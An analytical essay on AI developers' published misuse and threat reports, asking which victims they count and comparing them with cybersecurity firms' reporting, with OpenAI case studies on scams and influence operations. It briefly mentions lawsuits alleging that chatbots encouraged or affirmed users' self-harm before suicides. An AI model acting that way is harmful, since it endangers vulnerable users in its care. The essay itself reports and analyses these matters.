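# Whose harms AI developers count in their published misuse and threat reports

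## What threat reports are and how a harm comes to be counted

A threat report is an AI developer's public account of people who misused its models on its own services. A developer here is a company that trains AI models and offers them to others. Most threat reports are collections of case studies that describe who the offenders seem to have been, what they wanted from the model, and how the developer shut them out. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published threat reports since February 2024, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, since 2025. Outsiders normally cannot read what a developer's users typed, so for many kinds of misuse these reports are the most direct evidence they have.

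The first case study in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation the company named "Date Bait". A network very likely based in Cambodia posed as a dating and escort service, advertised on social media to young men in Indonesia, and persuaded those who replied to make a series of growing payments. OpenAI banned the accounts and wrote that the scheme was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month".

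A few months later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. The Index described a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google, in which the plaintiffs allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before the users killed themselves. Harm of this kind does not appear in OpenAI's February case studies, which deal with scams, covert propaganda and suspicious approaches to Americans, or among the seven harm areas that Anthropic covered in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

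The difference must come from the purpose of threat reports and the steps between a harm happening and a report including it. Severity cannot explain it, since a death is worse than a lost deposit.

### What a report contains

OpenAI sets out its scam and propaganda cases under four headings. Under "actor", its investigators describe who was behind the accounts and where they probably worked. "Behavior" covers what those people did, both on OpenAI's service and off it. "Completions" covers the outputs they got from the model, and "impact" covers the effect of the activity. OpenAI usually describes the disruption in one sentence, stating that it banned the accounts.

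Victims belong under "impact", where the evidence is often thin. In the "Date Bait" case, OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers had typed. Their messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI said it could not verify this. The "hundreds of victims" at the top of the case study therefore come from the scammers' own messages. In another case in the same report, people probably operating from China drafted flattering emails offering paid consulting work to US officials and policy analysts, but OpenAI could not establish whether the emails were sent.

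Some cases also include indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as web domains or account names, that others can use to recognise the same operation. Anthropic included a set with its account of a Russian espionage campaign. A ministry or a large firm has security staff who can search its records for these traces. The men in Indonesia had no such staff, so a list like this would have done little to help them.

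Three other kinds of document are easy to confuse with threat reports. One is the transparency page, which gives routine counts without describing individual cases. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline for January to June 2026. The CyberTipline is the US channel, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), to which companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The page also lists government requests for user data, with 620 for data other than content, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. In *Transparency reporting for generative AI* (2026), the Tech Coalition advises every company to publish counts of the abusive content and accounts it acted on, and of its reports to outside authorities. The Coalition is an industry body against online child sexual exploitation, funded by its member companies.

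A system card (or model card) accompanies a new model and describes how it behaved in tests, so most of the harms in it are potential. An incident database is a public collection of actual or alleged harms involving any company's models. Its compilers work mostly from news reports, so they can include a suicide covered by a newspaper without the developer's consent, but they can't include a scam that only the developer noticed until the developer publishes it.

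### From a rule to a printed case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the company's procedure in six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, share. Before any of these steps, the developer writes a usage policy, and misuse means a breach of that policy.

Counting only violations of a developer's rules leaves out a good deal of harm. OpenAI's rules forbid fraud, so it can ban a scammer. A user in despair who talks to a chatbot every night may have broken no rule, and if the chatbot's answers made things worse, there is no hostile actor to expose. A use that the developer regards as within its rules is also not counted as misuse, even if it causes harm. The Future of Life Institute recounts how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to questions about his company's possible role in a US strike on Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children.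 He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines, because a human kept the final decision.

Next, someone has to notice the misuse. Anthropic lists its detection tools, its enforcement team, "intelligence partners" and open sources as ways it does so. The list omits victims' complaints, though its enforcement staff may well receive some. OpenAI began investigating pro-Russian articles planted in African news outlets after a lead from Meta. Misuse is also hard to detect because much of it looks ordinary. In the October issue of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI placed much threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive. The consulting offers to US officials fell into this zone, and OpenAI admitted that the requests sometimes resembled plausible recruitment.

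A developer can also see only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's February 2026 report includes a Chinese law-enforcement effort to silence critics, and OpenAI found signs that the people running it also used AI models installed on their own machines. When somebody downloads a model and runs it privately, the developer can't read the conversations or ban the user.

Staff then investigate, but they cannot write up every case. In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts, found by automated safeguards and human investigators, that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Its September 2026 report covers part of the same period, and Anthropic says the section on hacking presents "some of" the operations its team disrupted. Investigators can see the offender's plan, draft message or stolen file, but they rarely see what happened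 to the person targeted.

The last step is choosing what to publish. Anthropic shares its findings with governments, partners and the public "when relevant", and warned in the introduction to its September report that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had identified. It did not say there how many cases it had chosen from. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that it had taken down "many scam operations" since it began reporting on them a year earlier, and that month's report includes two. The published cases are therefore not a fair sample of all cases, a distortion known as a selection effect. It works against common kinds of misuse, because a kind of fraud is no longer novel by the time it has ruined thousands of people.

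Choosing cases this way is reasonable because Anthropic hopes its findings will help other developers recognise similar patterns, and describing a new kind of attack is more useful for that than describing another romance scam. But readers will be misled if they treat these warnings as a survey of misuse.

Developers share some findings only with other companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement covers only national security and public safety. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but gave no details of which firms or what kinds of incident were involved.

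### The victim groups

The parties that AI misuse harms fall into eight victim groups:

- state bodies, such as ministries and armed forces
- companies
- defrauded consumers
- civil society, meaning activists, journalists, dissidents, minorities and non-profit groups
- children
- people in sexualised images that others made or shared without their consent
- the user, when the harm comes out of the user's own conversation with the model
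- the developer itself, above all through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one and which developers call theft when it breaks their terms

The list covers only misuse, so it leaves out civilians killed by a licensed military use. Its groups also overlap, and when they do, the number of victims depends heavily on the unit of counting. In the Russian espionage case, Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations. The intruders took more than 300,000 national identity records from one of them, a North African government technology authority. That theft has one victim in a count of organisations but hundreds of thousands in a count of people.

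Children are an example of a group that appears in one kind of document but not in another. OpenAI made at least 100,000 CyberTipline reports in half a year, but none of its February 2026 case studies involves child abuse, so someone who read only the case studies would not learn that the problem exists. Caution may partly explain the omission, since the Tech Coalition warns companies against publishing any detail that offenders could exploit.

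### Denominators and the Breakout Scale

A denominator is the total a count is drawn from, such as all accounts, all bans or all cases investigated. Readers of threat reports can easily get the denominator wrong. In the June issue of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI reported how many of its ten cases likely originated in China. The denominator is the ten cases OpenAI chose to publish, so the count doesn't show China's share of all ChatGPT misuse, let alone of all AI misuse.

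For influence operations, which are covert, coordinated efforts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them, there is an established measure. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), sorted them into six categories by how far they had spread:

1. The operation stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several platforms but one community, or several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
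4. Mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Nimmo designed the scale so that outsiders could apply it immediately, using evidence anyone can check, without knowing the operators' goals, and it does that well. In February 2026, OpenAI used it to rate a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The campaign's Facebook posts typically drew single-digit engagement, but regional news outlets published some of its articles, so OpenAI rated it at the low end of Category 4. According to the news site Bot Mutiny, OpenAI gave its first Category 5 rating in October 2026.

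But an operation can cause harm without reaching many people. A forged official letter that frightens one exile into silence may never spread. A 2026 paper, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, makes a related complaint, that the Breakout Scale works for operations that seek virality but fails for those that do not need wide exposure. It quotes Anthropic making the same point in a 2025 report on fake personas that built relationships with real users. For hacking, Anthropic tries to estimate "uplift", meaning how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of an attack. Uplift measures what the attacker gained and the Breakout Scale measures how far the operator got, so the victims' losses have to be counted separately.

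### Who publishes, and who does not

OpenAI and Microsoft made the first disclosure of this kind in February 2024, about hackers working for states. OpenAI then published collections of cases every few months. Since June 2026 it has also published accounts of just one or two operations each. These have covered Chinese influence operations targeting American AI policy (10 June), a Cambodian scam network (covered by TechRadar on 6 August), a Russian campaign (25 August), and Russian and Iranian "false fronts" (8 October). Anthropic's latest report came out on 10 September 2026, as The Next Web noted.

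The Future of Life Institute has the best single record for the other companies. It compared seven developers in July 2025 and nine a year later, with evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Developer | Threat reports on misuse of its own models | Other disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Regular since February 2024; October 2026 the latest | Counts of CSAM reports and government data requests |
| Anthropic | March, August and November 2025; September 2026 | Counts of banned accounts, appeals, CSAM reports and law-enforcement requests |
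| Google | January 2025, with later instalments from its threat-intelligence group | CSAM transparency report |
| Microsoft | February 2024, alongside OpenAI; later accounts through its security business | |
| Meta | None on record | Quarterly reports on its social platforms, which include influence operations; a pledge to update a model's safety report after a major incident |
| xAI | None on record | A stated aim of "public transparency" about risk management |
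| Mistral | None on record | None on record |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | None on record | Legal duties to report to Chinese authorities |
| Amazon | Outside the Index | CSAM transparency report |
| Moonshot | Outside the Index | |

"None on record" means that the Institute's researchers had listed no such report by June 2026, but one may still exist. For Google, they listed only the January 2025 report and missed the later ones. The Institute did not grade Amazon or Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, so it is unclear whether either has published such a report.

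A company with a blank in the table may still have misuse on its service. DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Moonshot all release models that anyone can download, so much of any misuse happens where they cannot observe it. A careless reader will also mistake the companies that publish the most for the ones with the most offenders.

Publication is also largely voluntary. OpenAI, which has the longest series of reports, told the Future of Life Institute in its survey that it has no written requirement to notify any external body of an incident. The Institute still praises OpenAI's reports, and its own examples of serious incidents have a similar emphasis. They are large-scale misuse, near misses, scheming by AI models and capabilities with severe national security implications. A scam that cheated several hundred men in Indonesia would probably not qualify. In 2026 the Institute added a separate indicator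 for how companies respond to harms that their systems cause or allegedly cause.

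## How cybersecurity firms under-reported attacks on civil society

Cybersecurity firms had been publishing threat reports for well over a decade before AI developers began, so scholars have had time to check whom those reports leave out. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) argued in *A tale of two cybers* that the firms systematically under-report attacks on civil society because of what they sell and who buys it.

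The paper opens with a case from October 2018. The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto unit that investigates digital attacks on civil society, reported that an operator linked to the Saudi government had put spyware on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada who ran a satirical YouTube channel. The spyware came from NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells only to governments. A day later, Jamal Khashoggi, a *Washington Post* journalist who had been planning a social media campaign with Abdulaziz, was murdered in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. The reasons for the murder are unknown, and the paper does not claim that the spyware led to it. The paper's point is that a small university unit found the infection, although a whole industry makes its living from finding spyware and similar threats.

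### Counting 700 reports

The authors collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. To be included, a report had to discuss a targeted threat, meaning an attack on chosen victims. They used a written coding guide to record whether civil society was the main focus of each report, a secondary focus with limited analysis, or only a passing mention. They also recorded where the victims were and which state, if any, the report blamed.

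Of the 629 commercial reports, 82 (13%) discussed an attack on civil society. Such attacks were the main focus of 22 reports (4%), a secondary focus of 30 and mentioned only in passing in 30. Only eight commercial reports followed the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, and two of them mentioned civil society. Meanwhile, the Citizen Lab, which traces the servers behind such spyware, found servers in 12 countries in 2012 and 51 in 2018.

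The firms also looked at some attackers more than others. When they blamed a state for an attack on civil society, they named China, Russia or Iran 88% of the time. The independent centres attributed six campaigns to those three countries and eleven to other governments, including three each to Ethiopia and Mexico. The firms reported no attacks on civil society in South America and only three in Africa, all in Egypt.

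Data from Access Now, a digital rights group that runs a free security helpline for activists and journalists, showed a much wider spread of cases across poorer countries. This difference affects any ranking of countries by reported attacks. Before the paper came out, Maschmeyer noted in *Eliminating a Blind Spot*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, that the United States had the second-largest share of reported threats to civil society, after China. The United States may well be a frequent target, but reports slanted towards richer countries would place it near the top in any case.

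It is unclear whether 13% is low, because the authors had no figure for what an unbiased sample would contain. They had decided beforehand that a small share would confirm their hypothesis and a majority would refute it, which leaves a wide range between the two. Maschmeyer told Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, that nobody knows how much is missing because there is no more objective dataset to compare with. The 71 independent reports cannot serve as that dataset, since research centres of this kind look for attacks on civil society, as the authors acknowledge, and Deibert himself directs one, the Citizen Lab. The reports prove that there were attacks the firms could have covered, but not how many.

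One of the paper's three case studies, on the hacking group APT28, comes closer to showing what share of targets belong to civil society. US prosecutors have tied APT28 to Russian military intelligence. In 2017 the Citizen Lab described how hackers, probably from APT28, stole emails from David Satter, a journalist critical of the Kremlin, and leaked them with false passages inserted. Satter was one target of a larger phishing campaign, in which the hackers tricked people into giving up their passwords. Civil society made up 21% of the targets, just behind governments at 24%. SecureWorks, a commercial firm, had examined a similar APT28 campaign in 2016 and found that 36% of the targets were civil society, second only to the military at 41%.

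If those two phishing campaigns are typical of APT28, commercial reports on the group should often mention activists and journalists. Of the 57 such reports in the dataset, 15 mention civil society, two of them as the priority. This is better evidence of under-reporting than the overall 13%, because it holds the attacker constant and part of it comes from a firm's own data. It isn't conclusive, because a report analysing one piece of malware sent to one defence ministry needn't mention journalists, and the two campaigns may not represent everything APT28 did.

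### How the sales model shapes the reports

Threat intelligence firms sell detailed private reports to subscribers and charge considerably more for tailored protection. Their public reports are free, so the firms need some other reason to write them.

The attacks a security firm investigates depend first on who asks it for help. In *The Ethics and Perils of APT Research* (2015), Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at the security company Kaspersky, explained that private investigations begin either with a request for help after a suspected breach or with a stray sample of malware. Unlike a bank, an exiled newspaper usually can't pay for that help.

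What else a cybersecurity firm sees depends on where its software is installed. Software on a bank's computers can send back traces of the next attack on the bank. If an activist's phone doesn't run the software, the firm learns nothing from it unless somebody passes the malware on. At this stage, the firm can miss attacks on activists without anyone there deciding to ignore them.

Firms choose which attacks to report publicly. Buyers find it hard to measure how well a security product works, so firms use these reports to show that their staff can analyse a difficult attack on an important target. Maschmeyer and his co-authors concluded that firms favour operations with an unusual technique, a prominent victim or a prominent attacker, based on public statements, earlier research and an interview with one threat researcher. Attacks on civil society usually lack an unusual technique and a prominent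 victim. Activists have weak defences, so cheap methods work on them. The Citizen Lab estimated that one campaign against Tibetan activists cost about $1,000.

Guerrero-Saade wrote that a public report was intended as a "PR-coup" that would bring in subscribers and win the industry's respect. He complained that marketing and public relations departments were setting priorities, and that analysts avoided hypotheses that might make desirable customers uncomfortable. *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* likewise treats publicly naming an attacker as a marketing tool for a company, since it displays the company's skill and often earns good press.

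Outsiders can't easily tell whether a firm missed an attack on civil society or saw it and left it out. An example in the 2020 paper suggests the latter. In 2018, the security company Trend Micro wrote that a group called Tropic Trooper focused on government, healthcare, transport and high-tech industry, but its list of indicators of compromise for the group included a web domain with "tibetnews" in its name. Trend Micro therefore had evidence pointing to Tibetan activists as targets, although its analysts may not have noticed what the domain meant.

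Politics also affects which attacks firms report. According to Guerrero-Saade, firms had dropped sensitive investigations under government pressure, even when customers had asked for them. *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Incidents* (Romanosky and Boudreaux, 2021) observed that US threat intelligence firms avoid openly attributing operations to the US government. *The rise of responsible behavior* (Yoffe, Matania and Sommer, 2025) found that Western firms' reports on Western attackers declined in number and depth between 2010 and 2022, and concluded that geopolitics increasingly influenced what the firms published. A firm is therefore even less likely to report an attack on a dissident when the attacker is the firm's own government.

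### Why the market supplies too little

Public threat reports are a public good in the economist's sense. Once a report is online, the firm can't keep non-payers from using it, and one person's use doesn't make it less useful to others. The firm pays for the whole investigation but everyone benefits, so it has reason to publish only if the publicity repays the cost. A report on a breached ministry may bring in subscribers, but a report on cheap phishing against activists takes up analysts' time to help people who will never become customers. It may still be very valuable to them, since a breach can expose an activist to arrest or death.

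The same incentives discourage accuracy. Firms can sell protection at least as well by exaggerating a threat as by describing it accurately, and readers can't easily spot the exaggeration.

When markets supply too little of a public good, the usual remedy is for the state to pay. Lenny Zeltser, security chief at the company Axonius, told Cybersecurity Dive that society should turn to taxpayer-funded bodies if it finds the coverage insufficient. "A Tale of Two Cybers" (2020) rejects a government-led solution on the grounds that state security agencies are the main threat to civil society and activists need to stay independent of them. It favors having foundations pay for more independent research.

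Their objection seems too sweeping. In *10,000 cases* (2021), Bedoya, Carbone and Cheng credit Sweden's development agency with making Access Now's helpline possible and list the Dutch, German and Canadian governments among its other donors. Government money can evidently pay for this work when an independent group runs it.

### What 13,308 reports add

In *The CTI Echo Chamber*, Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026) analysed a far larger collection of threat reports from the past two decades. They gathered 13,308 files from ten open sources and used an OpenAI model to extract the publisher, attacker, motive, victim's country and sector, and technical details from each. The same publisher or hacking group often appears under several names, so they then reviewed the names by hand and removed duplicates. Two experts checked the model's work on 100 reports. About 95% of the information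 it extracted was correct, and it found about 93% of what it should have extracted.

The victim analysis covers the 9,359 reports that deal with particular attackers, campaigns or malware. The United States was the most frequent target with 1,309 attacks, followed by Ukraine with 431. Government was the leading sector with 2,040 reports (21.8%), followed by information technology and finance. Non-profit groups, advocacy and civil society accounted for 335 reports, or 3.6%. Adding every report in the separate category for media and journalism would bring the share to less than 8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 13%, because the newer collection includes a great deal of ordinary cybercrime, but civil society was still a small part of the public record in this much larger sample.

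On average, any two publishers had in common 1.3% of everything that either reported. Among the 30 largest publishers, the average was 23.4%. Even for the 100 most frequently reported attackers, the best single source typically supplied less than 30% of the published information, and a reader would need about 14 sources to get nearly all of it. Some publishers concentrated heavily on one or two hacking groups, and 88% covered fewer than ten countries, fewer than ten sectors and fewer than ten attackers.

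The low overlap is consistent with each firm seeing mainly what its own products and regional offices bring in. The true overlap may be higher, since two firms that use different names for the same hacking group will seem to be tracking different attackers. The collection is also incomplete. When the authors checked the largest publishers' output for 2021, they found they had captured 58% of it. Because most of the sources are Western and commercial, readers cannot tell how far the totals reflect where attacks happen rather than where firms look.

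Combining many firms' reports will fill only the gaps that are specific to individual firms, such as a region where one has no office. The combined reports will still undercount attacks on activists, because hardly any of the firms depend on activists for revenue.

### Other explanations

The helpline data are limited evidence because, as Bedoya and her co-authors say, the cases are "not a scientific sample" and reflect relationships the helpline has built. Its first teams worked from Tunisia, Costa Rica and the Philippines. Between 2013 and 2020, the Middle East and North Africa accounted for 25.8% of cases, the largest share of any region, followed by Latin America and the Caribbean with 15.9%. In 2020, partner organisations referred 41% of the cases. The wide spread across poorer countries therefore partly reflects where the helpline had staff and partners.

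Requests for help also don't measure attacks directly. A third of the cases up to 2020 came from people who wanted advice before anything had gone wrong. Access Now's *Digital Security Helpline* (2024) gives 3,709 requests for 2023, up from 2,111 in 2020, but a better-known helpline would receive more requests even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

Security firms may also choose what to report by how dangerous or novel an attack is, which probably explains many individual reports but not the whole pattern. Danger is a good reason to report an attack, since one on a ministry can affect far more people than one on a single newsletter, and novelty is as sensible a criterion here as it is for Anthropic. However, commercial spyware is both sophisticated and dangerous to the people it targets, yet only eight of the 629 reports followed its use. Danger also doesn't explain why Western firms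 write less than they used to about Western attackers.

Limited visibility explains more of the under-reporting, and Cloudflare, which protects websites, offers a partial test of this explanation. Cloudflare gives free protection to more than 3,400 websites run by journalists, human rights defenders and other non-profit groups, so it can see attacks on people who don't pay. In June 2026, Woolbright, Funk and Bennett announced the company's first comprehensive report on those attacks in *Celebrating 12 years of Project Galileo*. Civil society groups had faced attempts to exploit website flaws at more than seven times the rate of other customers. That rate may overstate the difference, because groups that expect attacks have the most reason to apply for free protection. Still, a firm whose product covered activists did find and report attacks on them, though it took twelve years to produce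 a comprehensive report. That delay suggests that a firm must also decide to publish what it sees.

Maschmeyer and his co-authors do not accuse the firms of deliberately discriminating against civil society, and they say that their data can't establish the cause of the skew in reporting. The skew is well supported, but it is unclear how much of it comes from marketing and how much from where the sensors are.

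### Predictions for AI developers

Security firms tend to get their evidence from victims, usually paying customers. AI developers get theirs from the offender's account, whether or not the victim has ever paid for protection. Civil society should therefore appear in more than 13% of developers' threat reports, the share of commercial reports that mentioned it.

The choice of what to publish should change less. Developers also benefit from displaying skill, and Anthropic already picks its published cases partly for novelty. Their readers include companies and governments that buy their models and officials who may regulate them. If the theory carries over, published cases should also lean towards attackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and few should involve the US government, its allies or a large customer. A series of cases about allied governments spying on their critics would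 count against the theory. Routine fraud against people with little money should make up a smaller share of published cases than of banned accounts.

AI developers have a reason to stay silent that security firms mostly lack, because a developer that describes misuse of its own model admits that the model may have helped. A security firm that exposes an attack on someone else's software looks competent. A developer is therefore likely to prefer publishing cases in which it caught the offender early, and to be slowest to publish harms that its model did to its own users. A developer that wants to show how powerful its models are, or how urgently they need regulation, might be more willing to publish alarming cases, but this gives it little reason to describe a user's suicide.

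Because Google and Microsoft also have security businesses, their reports are likely to be the most similar to those of cybersecurity firms, with more ministries and companies among the victims and fewer activists than in other AI developers' reports.

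## OpenAI's reports on state propaganda, hacking and scams

OpenAI's series is the longest, so it is a natural first test of these predictions. OpenAI published 31 case studies from June 2025 to October 2026. Sixteen describe influence operations, and OpenAI traced 14 of those, with varying confidence, to China, Russia or Iran. None of the 31 has a child, a person in a sexualised image or a ChatGPT user in distress as its main victim.

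### Thirty-one cases

The count covers ten cases from June 2025, seven from October 2025, seven from February 2026, two from OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) and five from the shorter posts that began in July 2026. Each section with its own heading counts as one case, however many networks it describes. OpenAI sometimes republishes an old case as a separate web page, as it did with *Scam operations* (2025), but each case counts only once.

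Each case has one harm type, taken from OpenAI's heading. If the heading names two, the harm type is the aim that OpenAI considered primary. A country counts if OpenAI named it as the likely origin or sponsor, but not if the investigators only recognised a language or declined to attribute the case. The main victim is the group the offenders mainly targeted. Most influence operations were aimed at the general public, so "general audiences" has its own entry.

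| Harm type | Cases | Attributed country | Main victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operations | 16 | China 6, Russia 6, Iran 2, Philippines 1, several countries 1 | General audiences 14, civil society 1, the developer 1 |
| Hacking | 5 | China 2, none 3 | State bodies 1, consumers 1, mixed or unclear 3 |
| Scams | 5 | Cambodia 4, several countries 1 | Defrauded consumers 5 |
| Suspicious approaches to officials and experts | 2 | China 2 | State bodies 2 |
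| Fake job applicants | 1 | None | Companies 1 |
| Plans for surveillance | 1 | China 1 | Civil society 1 |
| Distillation | 1 | Not assigned | The developer 1 |
| **All** | **31** | **China 11, Russia 6, Cambodia 4, Iran 2, Philippines 1, several 2, none 5** | **General audiences 14, consumers 6, state bodies 3, civil society 2, the developer 2, companies 1, mixed or unclear 3** |

OpenAI is the victim in two cases. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The other case is an influence operation that OpenAI called an attack on itself.

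Counting operations instead of sections would give scams more weight. The October 2025 report groups at least four scam operations in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria into one section, but gives each influence operation its own.

As predicted, civil society appears more often in OpenAI's reports than in security firms' reports. It is the main victim in two cases, and in at least eight others the offenders attacked, approached or looked up an activist, a journalist, a minority or a non-profit group. Together these make up about a third of the cases, compared with 13% of the commercial security reports. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because OpenAI's cases include smear campaigns and the earlier count covered targeted digital attacks. The five hacking cases are a closer match, but they are too few to settle anything. Only one of them mentions civil society. In that case, OpenAI described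 Chinese-speaking hackers who targeted Taiwan's chip industry, American universities and think tanks, and ethnic and political groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party.

The attributions are also skewed in the direction the theory predicts. No case involves the US government. The closest to a case about an American ally involves a marketing company in the Philippines that flooded TikTok and Facebook with comments, many praising President Marcos. OpenAI named the company but not its client. The skew may reflect who runs most of these operations, which can't be determined from a count of published cases.

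Victims are hardest to find in the five hacking cases, none of which gives a number of people or organisations harmed. In four of them, OpenAI used the "impact" passage to report that it had found no evidence of ChatGPT giving the hackers new capabilities, which is relevant to the company's responsibility but not to anybody's losses. In the fifth, Russian-speaking hackers had hidden malware in a fake copy of a popular tool for video gamers, and OpenAI directly protected possible victims by working with the service hosting the file to take it down.

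### The dating scam in Indonesia

Indonesian men who answered adverts from the "Date Bait" scam network first talked to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which passed them on to human operators. The scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each man a "kill" value, their estimate of what they could take from him at the end. Judging by the messages they pasted into ChatGPT, they blocked a man and marked his case as closed once he had paid all he could.

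The estimate of "hundreds of victims a month" is unverified and based on messages about targets, some of whom may have stopped replying before they lost anything. OpenAI did not explain how it got from targets to victims. Its money figures may also be unreliable. One letter that OpenAI reproduced was a demand for 20.5 million rupiah from a victim. The caption gives this as $12,000, but it was about $1,200 at the early 2026 exchange rate of around 17,000 rupiah to the dollar.

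OpenAI had some information about who the men were. It published a redacted excerpt from one of the scammers' status reports, which listed each victim's identity and status, though the identities may have been only user names. OpenAI described no attempt to reach the men, their banks or the Indonesian police, and offered only a general commitment to work with industry and the authorities. It may have passed on details privately, and a company can have good reasons not to disclose that during a police investigation.

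In "False Witness", another scam in the same report, scammers posed as law firms and as the FBI's internet crime centre, and offered to recover money for people whom other fraudsters had already cheated. Some victims probably lost money twice. FBI officials warned that the scheme preyed on elderly people in particular. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms issued public alerts, but OpenAI cited no comparable alert for young men in Indonesia.

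### China's "cyber special operations"

The longest case study in the February 2026 report comes from a single ChatGPT account, which OpenAI linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report describing much the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

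The campaign seems to have done Takaichi little harm. OpenAI found its hashtag on several platforms, but real people had hardly responded. The campaign's most popular video on one YouTube channel had four views.

Chinese dissidents fared much worse, if the user's other reports are accurate. Those reports described a programme to silence critics at home and abroad. Operators had spread a fake obituary of the activist Jie Lijian, with pictures of a gravestone. They had set up a website with sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents and sent terrorist images to someone who supported Taiwan. Some had posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. Inside China, officers had arrested and interrogated a young woman they suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet.

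OpenAI could check only part of this. Voice of America had reported the false rumours of Jie's death in 2023. As the user claimed, X had restricted the account of another target, Hui Bo, but OpenAI couldn't confirm why. For the arrest and the fake immigration officials, it had only the user's word, and officials writing to their superiors have a motive to exaggerate. Some of the numbers don't read like boasting, though. In one update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 drew over 300 shares or comments.

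OpenAI rated the three other influence operations in that report on the Breakout Scale but did not rate this one. That was sensible, because the user said some dissidents posted less or gave up entirely, and the scale can't measure that.

OpenAI banned the account and named several of the targets, so those people can read what someone planned against them. It didn't mention contacting any of them directly, or telling the dissident in the United States, who may still believe that the warning came from real officials. However, a message from an American company could put a person inside China in more danger.

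### The scam workers in Poipet

A third case has two sets of victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, published on 31 July 2026, describes a network that probably worked in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet. Its operators ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and posed as police officers demanding fines. Much as in "Date Bait", the evidence of losses came from the scammers. They may have dealt with hundreds of targets, and mentioned individuals losing thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify the losses and did not identify the countries where the targets lived.

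Some of the scammers may have been victims too. Users in the network kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not determine what had happened to any particular person, but it noted that people who carry out scams can themselves be exploited.

Trafficked workers fit none of the eight victim groups. An earlier OpenAI report, from October 2025, described similar material from a scam centre in Myanmar that used ChatGPT to allocate dormitory places and draft staff announcements. The report listed these as day-to-day business tasks and did not raise the possibility of forced labour. It also noted that some operators there had asked about the penalties for people caught running scams. They might have been criminals weighing the risks or captives wondering what would happen to them if they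 escaped.

In the Poipet case, OpenAI began with a lead from WhatsApp and later shared indicators of compromise with other companies and "relevant authorities". This is more follow-up than it reported for the men in Indonesia, but it didn't name the authorities. Banning the accounts takes a tool away from the people running the compound but doesn't free the workers inside, and there is no public information on whether anyone looked for them or warned the targets.

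Influence operations can have overlooked victims too. In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign built around a fake research institute. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. One author page used a photograph of an Australian food chemistry professor and presented her as a migration expert. In October OpenAI described a Russian operation that employed researchers in Latin America. They apparently did not know whom they were working for, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). An Iranian operation disclosed in the same post used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The table lists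 all three operations under "general audiences", although each also used or deceived particular people, such as professors, local researchers or editors.

### The claim about spotting scams

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. This is the only figure in these reports comparing a misuse with a good use.

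The ratio compares how often people ask ChatGPT about a possible scam with how often they use it for scams. OpenAI put the first at "millions of times a month" but published no number for the second. It also didn't explain whether a "use" is a message, a conversation or an account, what period the estimate covers, or how it distinguished the two kinds of use. Because the estimate is "up to" three, a ratio of one would also fit it. OpenAI repeated the estimate on the reissued page without adding a method, and didn't update it in the February or July 2026 scam cases.

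Together, OpenAI's two statements imply that scammers use ChatGPT often. If people use it to check for scams "millions" of times a month, they do so at least two million times. If that is at most three times the number of scam uses, scammers use ChatGPT at least about 670,000 times a month. This assumes that both statements count the same kind of use over the same period, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed.

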